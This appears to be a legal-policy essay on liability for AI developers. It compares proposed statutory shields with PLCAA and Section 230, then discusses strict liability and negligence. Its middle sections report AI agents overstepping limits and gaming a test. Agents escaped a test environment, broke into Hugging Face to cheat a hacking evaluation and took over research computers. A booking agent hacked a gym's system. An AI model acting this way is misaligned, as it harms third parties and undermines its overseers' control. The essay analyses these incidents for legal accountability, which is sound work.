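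On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress to turn into law. It recommends that states not penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Jenner & Block, compares this possible shield with PLCAA and with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what others post.

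The framework has no legal force, and an important word in it, "penalise", is unclear. It could cover only fines and special AI laws, or also damages that a jury awards in an ordinary negligence suit. The framework would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Negligence law is also generally applicable, so the FSU victims could argue that the framework does not bar their suits. OpenAI could argue that a shield that allowed such suits would be almost useless.

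In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from liability for harm that occurs when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and keep them up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

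| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | When it applies | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCAA | Gun makers, sellers and their trade associations | Someone misuses a gun unlawfully | Six exceptions, including knowing violations of gun-sale laws |
| Section 230 | Websites and other online services | The claim is over content that someone else provided | Federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking |
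| White House framework | AI developers | A third party breaks the law with a model | States keep their generally applicable laws |
| RISE Act | AI developers | A professional uses AI to serve a client | Developers must publish documents and not be reckless |

PLCAA is the closest model for the White House proposal because both shield companies from liability for other people's crimes. Copying it would probably end most of the FSU claims, because its exception for defective products doesn't apply when someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act. Its exception for supplying someone who seems dangerous could be more useful against AI developers than against gun makers, since a chatbot's developer may see much more evidence of danger than a gun shop does.

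Section 230 applies whether or not the user committed a crime, so it can protect a website that hosts an ordinary insult. Courts have generally applied it even when the website knew about the harmful post. It fits chatbots poorly because it protects a company only from liability for someone else's content, and a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content isn't protected. Joshi anticipates a Section 230 defence in her complaint and argues that OpenAI helped create ChatGPT's answers.

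She seems to have the better argument, because Ikner wrote the questions and the model wrote the answers. A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's words. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, wrote in April that nobody had properly tested Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. Tran suggests AI companies have avoided testing it because they might lose. When a radio host sued OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, the company won under ordinary defamation law without using Section 230.

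The RISE Act wouldn't help OpenAI in the FSU cases because Ikner wasn't using ChatGPT to serve a client. The bill's premise is that a professional will check the model's work and that the client can sue the professional. Under a similar rule in drug law, a manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor. But the manufacturer remains liable if the drug itself is defective, whereas the RISE Act could protect a developer from claims over its model's errors. If a doctor reasonably relies on an AI system that misreads a scan, the patient might be unable to win a claim against either the doctor or the developer.

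Another proposal, from Senator Ted Cruz, would let AI developers apply for two-year waivers from regulations, renewable up to four times, for up to ten years in total. A regulatory waiver is not immunity from injury suits. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would expand developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will each lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The case for a shield

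The most persuasive argument for shielding developers is that a general-purpose tool inevitably helps some criminals. People also plan crimes with search engines, phones and word processors, and nobody expects the makers of those products to compensate every victim. If AI developers had to, they might make their models refuse any question a criminal could ask, and most of the people refused would be innocent.

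Ordinary negligence law makes developers pay only for injuries that their own carelessness helped to cause, not for every crime a user commits. Tran writes that companies are not liable for third parties' use of legally marketed products. That is broadly true, but a company can be liable if it should have expected the crime and could reasonably have prevented it. Courts could use the same limits to dismiss weak cases against AI developers without a new statute.

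Supporters of a shield can answer, as supporters of PLCAA did, that even unsuccessful suits are expensive. By September 2026, OpenAI faced over 50 suits for consumer harm and wrongful death, including 30 new ones over Tumbler Ridge (Dupré 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the number could grow quickly, and no one knows how large the awards will be.

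The existing suits probably don't threaten OpenAI's survival. If each of 50 suits cost as much as Remington's $73 million settlement over Sandy Hook, the total would be $3.65 billion. According to Joshi's complaint, OpenAI's revenue is $2 billion a month, so the total is less than two months of revenue, though revenue isn't profit. A small developer might not survive even one such payment. That is a reason to consider insurance or a cap on damages for small companies, but not necessarily to protect the largest ones from all such claims.

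Supporters also worry about conflicting state laws. One state might require a chatbot's developer to report users' threats, while another might punish the developer for revealing private conversations. The developer can't always know which state a user is in. A single national rule, which the White House framework proposes, would be easier to follow.

This is a good argument for a national standard, but a shield alone doesn't create one. Congressman Josh Gottheimer has said that overriding state laws works only if federal law effectively replaces them. PLCAA's supporters could at least say that gun sales were already heavily regulated, but no comparable federal system exists for AI developers. A shield without new federal duties could leave a careless company with little legal reason to improve.

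### The case against a shield

The developer is often the only party other than the criminal with a chance to prevent the harm. Neither the people in the FSU student union nor the police could have known what Ikner was typing. Since the criminal usually can't pay, a law that also protected the developer would leave victims to bear the cost of the developer's decision not to build a safeguard.

A supporter of the shield could object that a company's ability to prevent a crime doesn't always give it a duty to do so. Phone companies could prevent some murders by listening to every call, but few people would want them to. This is a strong objection to a broad duty to monitor, but it is weaker when a company's systems already analyse the conversation to decide how to respond and the safeguard would only change the response.

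The other main objection is that nobody knows where a developer's design ends and a user's misuse begins. Tran points out that a chatbot's answers result from both its design and the user's words. In the FSU cases, the plaintiffs call the failure to connect Ikner's questions a design defect, while OpenAI calls the same events a third party's crime. Both descriptions could be true, but a statute that protects developers from liability for misuse would require judges to choose one.

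This would also affect state legislatures. Tran's example is a California law, SB 243, that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. A state could probably still enforce a specific rule like that, because a developer that ignores it breaks the law regardless of what its users do. A broad duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards would be easier to challenge as a penalty for what users did. The safeguard most relevant to the FSU shooting, detecting danger across many conversations, falls under this broader kind of duty.

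Supporters can answer that courts routinely handle unclear boundaries and that states could write clearer rules. Clearer rules would be an improvement if legislators knew which safeguards worked, but the technology changes every few months, so legislators are likely to be behind. Courts can adapt ordinary negligence law to a new danger without waiting for a statute.

Congress could limit protection to developers that take reasonable precautions. A developer might qualify by testing whether its models give dangerous help, reviewing serious threats and letting outsiders check its safeguards. This would give developers more certainty and still reward safety, which PLCAA generally doesn't do. It would be hard to decide which precautions are enough and to keep the list current.

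Even a broad shield for developers against liability for users' crimes would not cover every harm. Cooper and colleagues point out that the White House framework contains little about AI that acts against or without human authority. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to, there may be no crime by a third party for the shield to cover.

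## Harm by an AI agent that nobody instructed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Neither a criminal nor anyone at OpenAI had asked them to do it. The gun, pressure-cooker and battery cases are hardest to apply to this kind of harm.

### What counts as an uninstructed act

An agent given a lawful task, such as collecting a tenant's overdue rent for a landlord, commits an uninstructed act when it takes a harmful step that no human chose.

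- If he tells the agent to get into the tenant's bank account, he is using it to commit a crime.
- If the agent bills the tenant for $9,000 instead of $900, it has made an ordinary software error. Sending a bill was the right step, and the agent got it wrong.
- If the agent gets into the bank account without being told to, because that is the quickest way to collect the money, it has committed an uninstructed act.

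A landlord who says "I don't care how you do it" falls between the first case and the last, because he comes close to inviting the break-in without choosing it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

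Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other online services.

A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. It adds that agents gained control of some of OpenAI's research computers and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company calls such behaviour "dangerous actions that no human directed".

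That description is fair, and OpenAI didn't choose the target that the agents hacked outside the test. But it did choose the exercise, in which it told them to hack.

Some reports say that 700 agents took part and others say about 1,200. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, counted more than 1,200 agents that exchanged messages about the attack, and that about 700 of them carried it out. OpenAI was running all of them, so the number matters little for its liability.

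Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. Alabama opened an investigation later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). It is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls violated consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

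California's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the start of October (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served one (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that OpenAI broke the law.

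Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent." A lack of malice would help OpenAI against a criminal charge but not against a negligence claim. A product liability claim would be difficult because OpenAI never sold the research model. Hugging Face would also have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation.

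### A place in a full fitness class

A smaller incident in Australia is closer to how most people will use agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and told his agent to find him one. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking system and gave him another customer's place.

Suppose the same thing happened in the United States, with an agent the deployer had built on another company's model. The older cases offer three ways to describe it.

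Gun makers blame the harm on a third party's crime, but the deployer and developer have no criminal third party to blame. The only other person involved is the user, and asking for a place in a full class isn't a crime, since somebody might cancel. The agent isn't a person in law, so a developer that blames it is blaming its own product.

The companies might instead argue that the user misused the agent, perhaps by giving it too much freedom and leaving it unsupervised overnight. This is more plausible, but it probably wouldn't help them much. People will ask agents for things that have sold out, so a deployer should expect such requests and design for them, just as the maker of a pressure cooker should expect cooks to pull at the lid.

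The pressure-cooker cases also differ in who was hurt. The careless cook was usually the victim, so a jury could reduce her damages by her share of the blame. The person who lost the place in the class did nothing wrong, so a jury would have no reason to reduce the damages, and the user's carelessness would make him another defendant.

Pearson (2026) would give people who use AI a "negligence shield", arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable. That seems fair to a user who made an ordinary request, but too generous to one who had seen their agent break into a website the week before.

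The last possibility is to describe the agent's behavior as a malfunction, like a battery bursting. This is harder to argue because the agent did get the man his place in the class. But an ordinary customer doesn't expect a booking assistant to break into computers, so the agent arguably fails the consumer-expectation test. It might also fail the risk-utility test if the deployer could cheaply have made it stop and report that the class was full.

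| Description | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's crime | Liable, and perhaps guilty of an offence | Can blame the user, unless it should have expected and prevented the crime | Can do the same, and might get a statutory shield |
| Foreseeable misuse | May share liability if his instructions were careless | May be liable for failing to limit what the agent could do | May be liable if a safer model or a better warning was feasible |
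| Malfunction | Probably not liable for an ordinary request | May be liable for its own settings, or as a seller of the product | May be liable for a defective model or careless testing |

Harm that nobody instructed is most like a product malfunction, because the user made an ordinary request and the agent carried it out in a way the user had no reason to expect. The deployer and developer would then argue over whose part failed, as the makers of a battery pack and its cells might. If the deployer had removed a step where the user approves each action, the rule for component makers would favour the developer.

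The person who lost the place would still have a weak case, because she has lost only the price of a class. The gym might have spent thousands of dollars checking its system, but that is a financial loss too. The gym's best claim may be against the user for breach of contract, if he had agreed to terms that made him responsible for anything done through his account. If the agent had instead taken the place of a patient at a clinic, and the patient had become seriously ill while waiting, she could sue for physical injury and would have a much better chance.

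### Whether the developer must foresee the exact act

An agent that chooses its own steps may do things nobody has seen before, so its developer can often say it didn't foresee what happened. The washing machine's maker in the Ohio case won on similar reasoning.

American courts usually require a defendant to foresee the general kind of harm but not exactly how it happens. A shop that leaves a paraffin heater beside a pile of newspapers should foresee a fire, and it can't escape liability by arguing that it didn't foresee a cat knocking the heater over.

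*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, raises the concern that developers will avoid liability by arguing that the way an agent caused the harm was "novel, complex, or obscure". It argues that this would put the loss on the wrong party. It says AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making the systems understandable.

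That claim is too strong if it means that developers could have built an equally capable system that they fully understood, because nobody yet knows how to do that. But developers can choose whether to let a system they don't understand act on other people's computers, and how closely to watch it, which is enough for the argument.

Foreseeability can matter at three points in a negligence case: when the judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, when the jury decides whether the defendant was careless, and when the court considers proximate cause. A developer can therefore make much the same argument at each point, that the harm was unforeseeable, and can defeat the negligence claim by succeeding at any one of them.

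The article proposes the largest change at the first stage, where courts would replace detailed inquiries into duty with clear general rules that favour plaintiffs. A court might hold, for example, that anyone who releases an autonomous agent owes a duty of care to the people it could physically injure. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding carelessness and proximate cause, and would keep existing law where it already favours plaintiffs.

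This seems a sensible compromise. It would stop a judge from dismissing a case early because the agent did something strange, but a careful developer could still win. But developers would have to defend more weak cases for longer. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help Hugging Face or the person who lost her place at the gym.

OpenAI's position on foreseeability looks weak. The break-in may well have been "an unprecedented cyber incident", as OpenAI called it, but one of the Ohio judges pointed out that a misuse can be foreseeable without having happened before. OpenAI had also built an isolated test environment to keep its agents off the internet. Like the safety plug in the Presto pressure cooker, that barrier suggests that the company foresaw the danger.

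OpenAI also had warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several of them. OpenAI says that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was. OpenAI can fairly say that signs look clearer in hindsight, but it is a poor excuse that one part of the company didn't know what another part had seen.

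There is also evidence that a precaution was feasible. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running during these tests. The company says the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A plaintiff would quote that statement to the jury, but OpenAI could answer that the August version benefited from what the company had since learned.

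A company that expects its report to be used in a lawsuit may publish less next time. One response, described in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), is to offer companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose more. That could produce better information, but victims would lose their claims.

### Why "the employer pays" doesn't settle it

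At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this to summarize the case for holding OpenAI responsible.

If the agents had been employees, Hugging Face could have relied on vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong. An employer is normally liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. For example, a pizza shop is normally liable if its driver runs a red light during a delivery and injures someone.

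The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that treating AI agents the same way would not make the employer liable, because an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. The pizza driver committed one by breaking a legal duty to drive carefully. An AI agent can't commit a tort because it has no legal duties to break.

A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this may be workable but worries that it would hide important differences between people and AI systems. For example, an agent can read a website's entire terms of use in a second, so it might be reasonable to expect more of it than of a person. But an agent might also act on a message that a person would immediately recognize as a joke.

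The alternative is to give AI agents legal duties of their own. The agent in the fitness-class example would then have broken its duty not to enter the booking system. Whoever it was working for might have to pay, so the agent wouldn't need rights or a bank account.

The proposal solves the problem of the missing tort but doesn't settle who the employer is. At OpenAI, the employer was easy to identify because the company had trained the agents, was running them and had set their task. In the fitness-class example, the user set the task, the deployer ran the service and the developer trained the model. The user looks more like a taxi passenger than like the driver's employer, and passengers aren't liable for the driver's speeding. The deployer is probably closest to an employer, since it offers the agent's services to the public and decides what the agent may do.

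An employer is also liable only for harm an employee causes in the course of the job. The pizza shop might not be liable if the driver stopped to rob a bank. The agent that hacked the gym was still trying to do what the user had asked, so the hack would probably fall within the job. The Hugging Face agents are harder to place because they were trying to pass OpenAI's test by cheating.

Victims don't need vicarious liability if the company was itself careless. A shop that gives a van to a driver it knows is drunk is liable for its own negligence, and the same would be true of a company that let a badly tested agent act on other people's computers. Vicarious liability matters mainly when the company was careful, or when nobody can prove that it wasn't.

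### Reaching a jury without proof of carelessness

Ramakrishnan proposes that if an AI system does something that closely resembles an intentional wrong, such as hacking or fraud, a negligence claim should go to a jury even if there is no other proof that the developer was careless. The jury could infer from the behaviour alone that something had gone wrong in how the developer trained, tested or supervised the system.

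This resembles the malfunction doctrine in the battery cases, but the inference is about the company's care rather than a defect in the product. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data.

Under this rule, the gym would have to show that the agent broke in and that a person who did the same would have committed an intentional wrong. It wouldn't need an expert to explain why the agent did it. The developer could respond with evidence of its testing and safeguards, and the jury could still find for the developer.

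The rule makes most sense if careful developers' agents rarely do such things. Suppose that careless developers' agents hack somebody nine times as often, per task, as careful developers' agents. If each group handles half of all tasks, careless developers' agents commit 90% of the hacks, so inferring carelessness from a hack is right 90% of the time. If careful developers handle 90% of the tasks, their agents commit half of the hacks, so the inference is right only half the time. The rule could therefore become less accurate as the industry becomes safer.

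Another justification doesn't depend on these numbers. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, so it is reasonable to make the developer explain itself, particularly when the agent's behaviour would be criminal in a person.

Deciding which behaviour qualifies would be harder. Breaking into a computer clearly does, unlike giving a wrong answer about mushrooms. But an agent that exaggerates a used car's condition to sell it might be committing something like fraud, or might have misread the service history. If the seller were human, the court would ask whether he knew the truth. An agent's written reasoning may help answer that question, but it isn't equivalent to a confession. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's reasoning included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion continued. That sentence would be powerful evidence of intent if a human employee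 had written it. Coming from an agent, it at least shows that somebody monitoring the reasoning could have seen the problem.

The rule could also be unfair to a developer whose agent did harm because an outsider tricked it. The developer should be able to show that this happened, and the jury could then consider whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions against such tricks.

### California's AB 316

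California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The statute applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The Future of Life Institute's template for state law has a similar clause.

The statute covers users as well as companies, so the man who wanted the fitness class couldn't escape a claim just by saying that his agent had acted on its own. He could still argue that he had made an ordinary request and had no reason to expect a break-in.

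Under AB 316, a victim must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. Defendants keep their other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

The exception for foreseeability could matter a great deal because it lets a developer argue that no reasonable test would have revealed that the agent might cause the harm. That argument is legitimate if it is true. But a developer could also use it to reintroduce the excluded defense that the agent, not the developer, was responsible, by stressing how independently the agent acted. Judges will have to prevent this, which will be easier if they ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

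### Computer-crime law and the AI Agent Accountability Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law.

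Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know that its agents might do this. He thinks that after several incidents, another one is "at a minimum knowing". That is a good argument for negligence but a weaker one for a crime. As in Mexico's suit against the gun makers, general knowledge may not be enough. A developer may know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that a particular agent is about to hack a particular company. But developers have much more control over their agents than gun makers have over dealers.

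Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the CFAA with their AI Agent Accountability Act. Targeted News Service carried Hawley's announcement of the bill on 1 October 2026. The bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It faces the same January 2027 deadline as the other pending bills.

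The bill has a separate test for each group, as summarised by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knows or should know that its agent is capable of hacking.

Federal and state attorneys general could enforce both rules. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

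The man in the fitness-class example would probably not be liable, because he didn't know what his agent would do. The agent's developer would be at much greater risk, since any leading developer should know by now that its agents can hack. The dispute would be over whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would face the same problem over the Hugging Face incident, because it was running the test to find out how well its models could hack.

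"Should know" is a negligence standard, which is a low standard for sending somebody to prison. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan differently, as liability for reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Recklessness would be a better standard for the criminal part of the bill, with negligence left to the civil part.

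Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee mostly worried that regulation would put the United States behind China. Bailey pointed out that computer-crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology, and wasn't sure that rewriting the CFAA for AI agents would help. Ohm thought that ordinary tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could also be used against developers, without proof of criminal intent.

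### The CLAIM Act and the administration's position

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a civil liability proposal called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Targeted News Service describes it as a discussion draft to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. Members publish discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so the CLAIM Act is at an earlier stage than the senators' proposal.

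*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also reports that it aims to help people harmed by AI systems sue for damages. This focus on third parties is sensible because an agent's users have a contract with its supplier and can stop using it, while the people whose computers it breaks into have neither protection.

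The Trump administration has resisted new rules but says it wants companies to answer for their agents under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others prefer liability to regulation. After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, the president's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

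That is hard to reconcile with the shield that the White House recommended in March, unless the administration wants developers to be liable for what their agents do uninstructed but not for what criminals do with them. Developers would then have a strong incentive to blame every incident on a criminal user, and the agent's logs would often be the best evidence of whether that was true.

Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and that few precedents show who is liable for an agent's actions or how careful a developer must be. Lawsuits could set those precedents, but only if someone has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Nobody is likely to sue a developer over one fitness class, even if the developer's agents are doing the same thing to thousands of gyms.

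## Whether developers should pay without proof of fault

A demolition company has to pay if its explosives crack a neighbour's wall, even if it followed every safety rule. But if an AI agent breaks into a gym's booking system, the gym usually has to show that the agent was defective or that somebody was careless to get compensation. Some legal scholars and campaigners want the law to treat developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, more like the demolition company.

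### Abnormally dangerous activities

The demolition company is liable because blasting is an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning that it is uncommon and can seriously injure other people even when done carefully. Storing poisonous gas and keeping a pet tiger are other examples. In older cases, courts called such activities "ultrahazardous".

Strict liability for defective products differs from strict liability for dangerous activities such as blasting. Someone injured by a battery has to prove that it was defective, while someone injured by blasting has to prove only the damage and its cause. The rule for dangerous activities also applies to whoever carries them out, whether or not they have sold anything. It could therefore cover a model that a developer uses only internally, which product liability probably doesn't.

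Shooting victims tried to use this rule against gun makers. The Fifth Circuit decided two of their cases together in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corporation* (1985). In one, a man shot at somebody he had fought with outside a Louisiana bar and instead hit and paralysed a bystander, Joseph Perkins. In the other, a man kidnapped and murdered a medical student, Kathy Newman. Newman's mother and Perkins argued that selling small handguns to the general public was an ultrahazardous activity. The court ruled for the makers, for three reasons.

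- Every Louisiana case that had imposed this kind of liability concerned land or buildings.
- The activity itself must cause the injury, and the defendant must be the one carrying it out. Courts had held blasters liable, but not the makers of the explosives.
- The activity must be dangerous without anyone else's misconduct. Louisiana's supreme court had limited the rule to activities that can injure people "even when conducted with the greatest prudence and care". It had left out the transmission of electricity, because accidents with power lines almost always involve somebody's mistake.

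The judges also agreed with another federal appeals court that a ruling against the manufacturers would amount to "a handgun ban by judicial fiat". Maryland's highest court made manufacturers of some cheap handguns strictly liable that year, but it had to invent a new legal theory to do so.

Training a model has nothing to do with land either, but that limit came from Louisiana's civil code, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. How far the other two reasons protect an AI developer depends on how the harm happened. If a customer uses a chatbot to plan a murder, the developer resembles the maker of the explosives. But OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no outsider had misused them. The break-in is more like a 1971 Louisiana case in which poisonous gas escaped from a chemical plant and injured a fireman working next door.

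Hugging Face would still find it awkward to argue both abnormal danger and negligence. To show that running such agents is abnormally dangerous, it would have to argue that they can escape from even a careful developer, but in a negligence claim it would argue that a careful developer would have stopped them.

A plaintiff would also have to address how common AI is. The Second Restatement treats common usage as one factor against calling an activity abnormally dangerous, and the Third excludes any activity in common usage. Few companies train frontier models today, but Ramakrishnan expects models with dangerous abilities to spread. Louisiana's supreme court called transmitting electricity "an everyday occurrence" even though few companies do it, so a court might say the same about AI.

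Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Strict liability would therefore probably have to come from legislatures. Calo thinks negligence law can still push developers to test their models better, as it has in computer security.

### Weil's argument

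Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts can and should treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. He develops the same argument, which has four premises, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

1. Nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer can follow best practice and still release a dangerous model.
2. Negligence law asks mainly whether the developer followed accepted practices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk.
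3. Strangers can't protect themselves through the market. A dissatisfied customer can change to another model, but someone whose identity an agent steals was never a customer.
4. A developer that pays for all the harm will weigh it against the benefits, using its own knowledge of the model. Legislators don't have to agree first on how dangerous AI is.

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, an earlier article by Henson, reaches a similar conclusion, partly because AI's creators admit that they don't know what it can do. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking large profits from AI.

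Ramakrishnan disputes the second premise. Courts can find that it was careless to do something at all, however carefully the defendant did it. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

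He seems to be right about the law, but Weil's worry is realistic in practice. A jury can easily understand that a developer skipped a standard test, but would struggle much more to decide that a model used by millions of people should never have been released. Judges in the gun cases were very reluctant to let juries make that kind of decision.

Weil also worries about causation. A victim who proves that the developer skipped a test must then prove that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody understands the model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement. For instance, if a maker gave no warning, many courts presume that the victim would have followed one.

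Weil helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The victims could sue the developer if the same conduct by a human would be a tort. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would not hold developers liable when a user deliberately commits a crime, so it avoids much of the difficulty in *Perkins*.

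### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a bill for states, separate from its product liability template. The bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), explains who would pay and when.

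- The bill covers general-purpose models that can cause catastrophic harm and whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims can count a single event or any period of twelve months.
- Only frontier developers pay. If several of them contributed, a victim could collect the whole sum from any one, and the developers would then divide it among themselves.
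- A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or altered version for five years.
- As under the template, developers can't blame the model or use contracts to make deployers pay.

These thresholds exempt most uses of AI from strict liability, but they also exclude most victims. The attacks at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge together killed ten victims. A city that suffered $990 million in property damage might have to prove negligence or a defect, while one that suffered $1 billion would not. The twelve-month rule might also cover more than the bioweapons and infrastructure failures that the institute emphasises. If a popular chatbot caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the victims' families could argue that the deaths together were catastrophic.

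If only one state passed such a law, developers might move elsewhere. Weil points out that they would still be liable for harming people in that state, although courts might struggle to collect from a foreign company with no assets there.

### When the wrongdoer can't pay

If a user commits a crime with a model, the law could make only the user pay. Erdil (2024) explains in *Liability regimes for AI* when that is enough, using the example of a school shooter, the shop that sold the gun and the company that made it.

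If everyone involved could pay damages, it would matter little whom the law held liable, because they could divide the cost by contract. A gun shop that was liable for its customers' shootings could require each buyer to take out insurance, and insurers would charge risky buyers more or turn them away. But most school shooters can't pay the damages a court could award (they are "judgment-proof"). Requiring gun owners to buy insurance wouldn't solve this, because a shooter might steal the gun, and a shop that wasn't liable would have little reason to spend more on preventing theft.

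Erdil concludes that liability for very large harms should fall on whoever is most able to pay, usually the largest company involved, and that liability for small harms should fall on whoever can most easily prevent them, usually the user. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* similarly favours making gun makers or sellers pay for most of the damage that exceeds the shooter's own wealth. The US Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) does nearly the opposite, shielding gun makers and sellers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

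Suppose a use of an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $10,000. A user who owns $100,000 can't lose more than that, so his expected loss is only $100. A $2,000 safeguard would remove 80% of the risk.

- The safeguard prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying.
- It saves the user only $80, so he has no reason to buy it.
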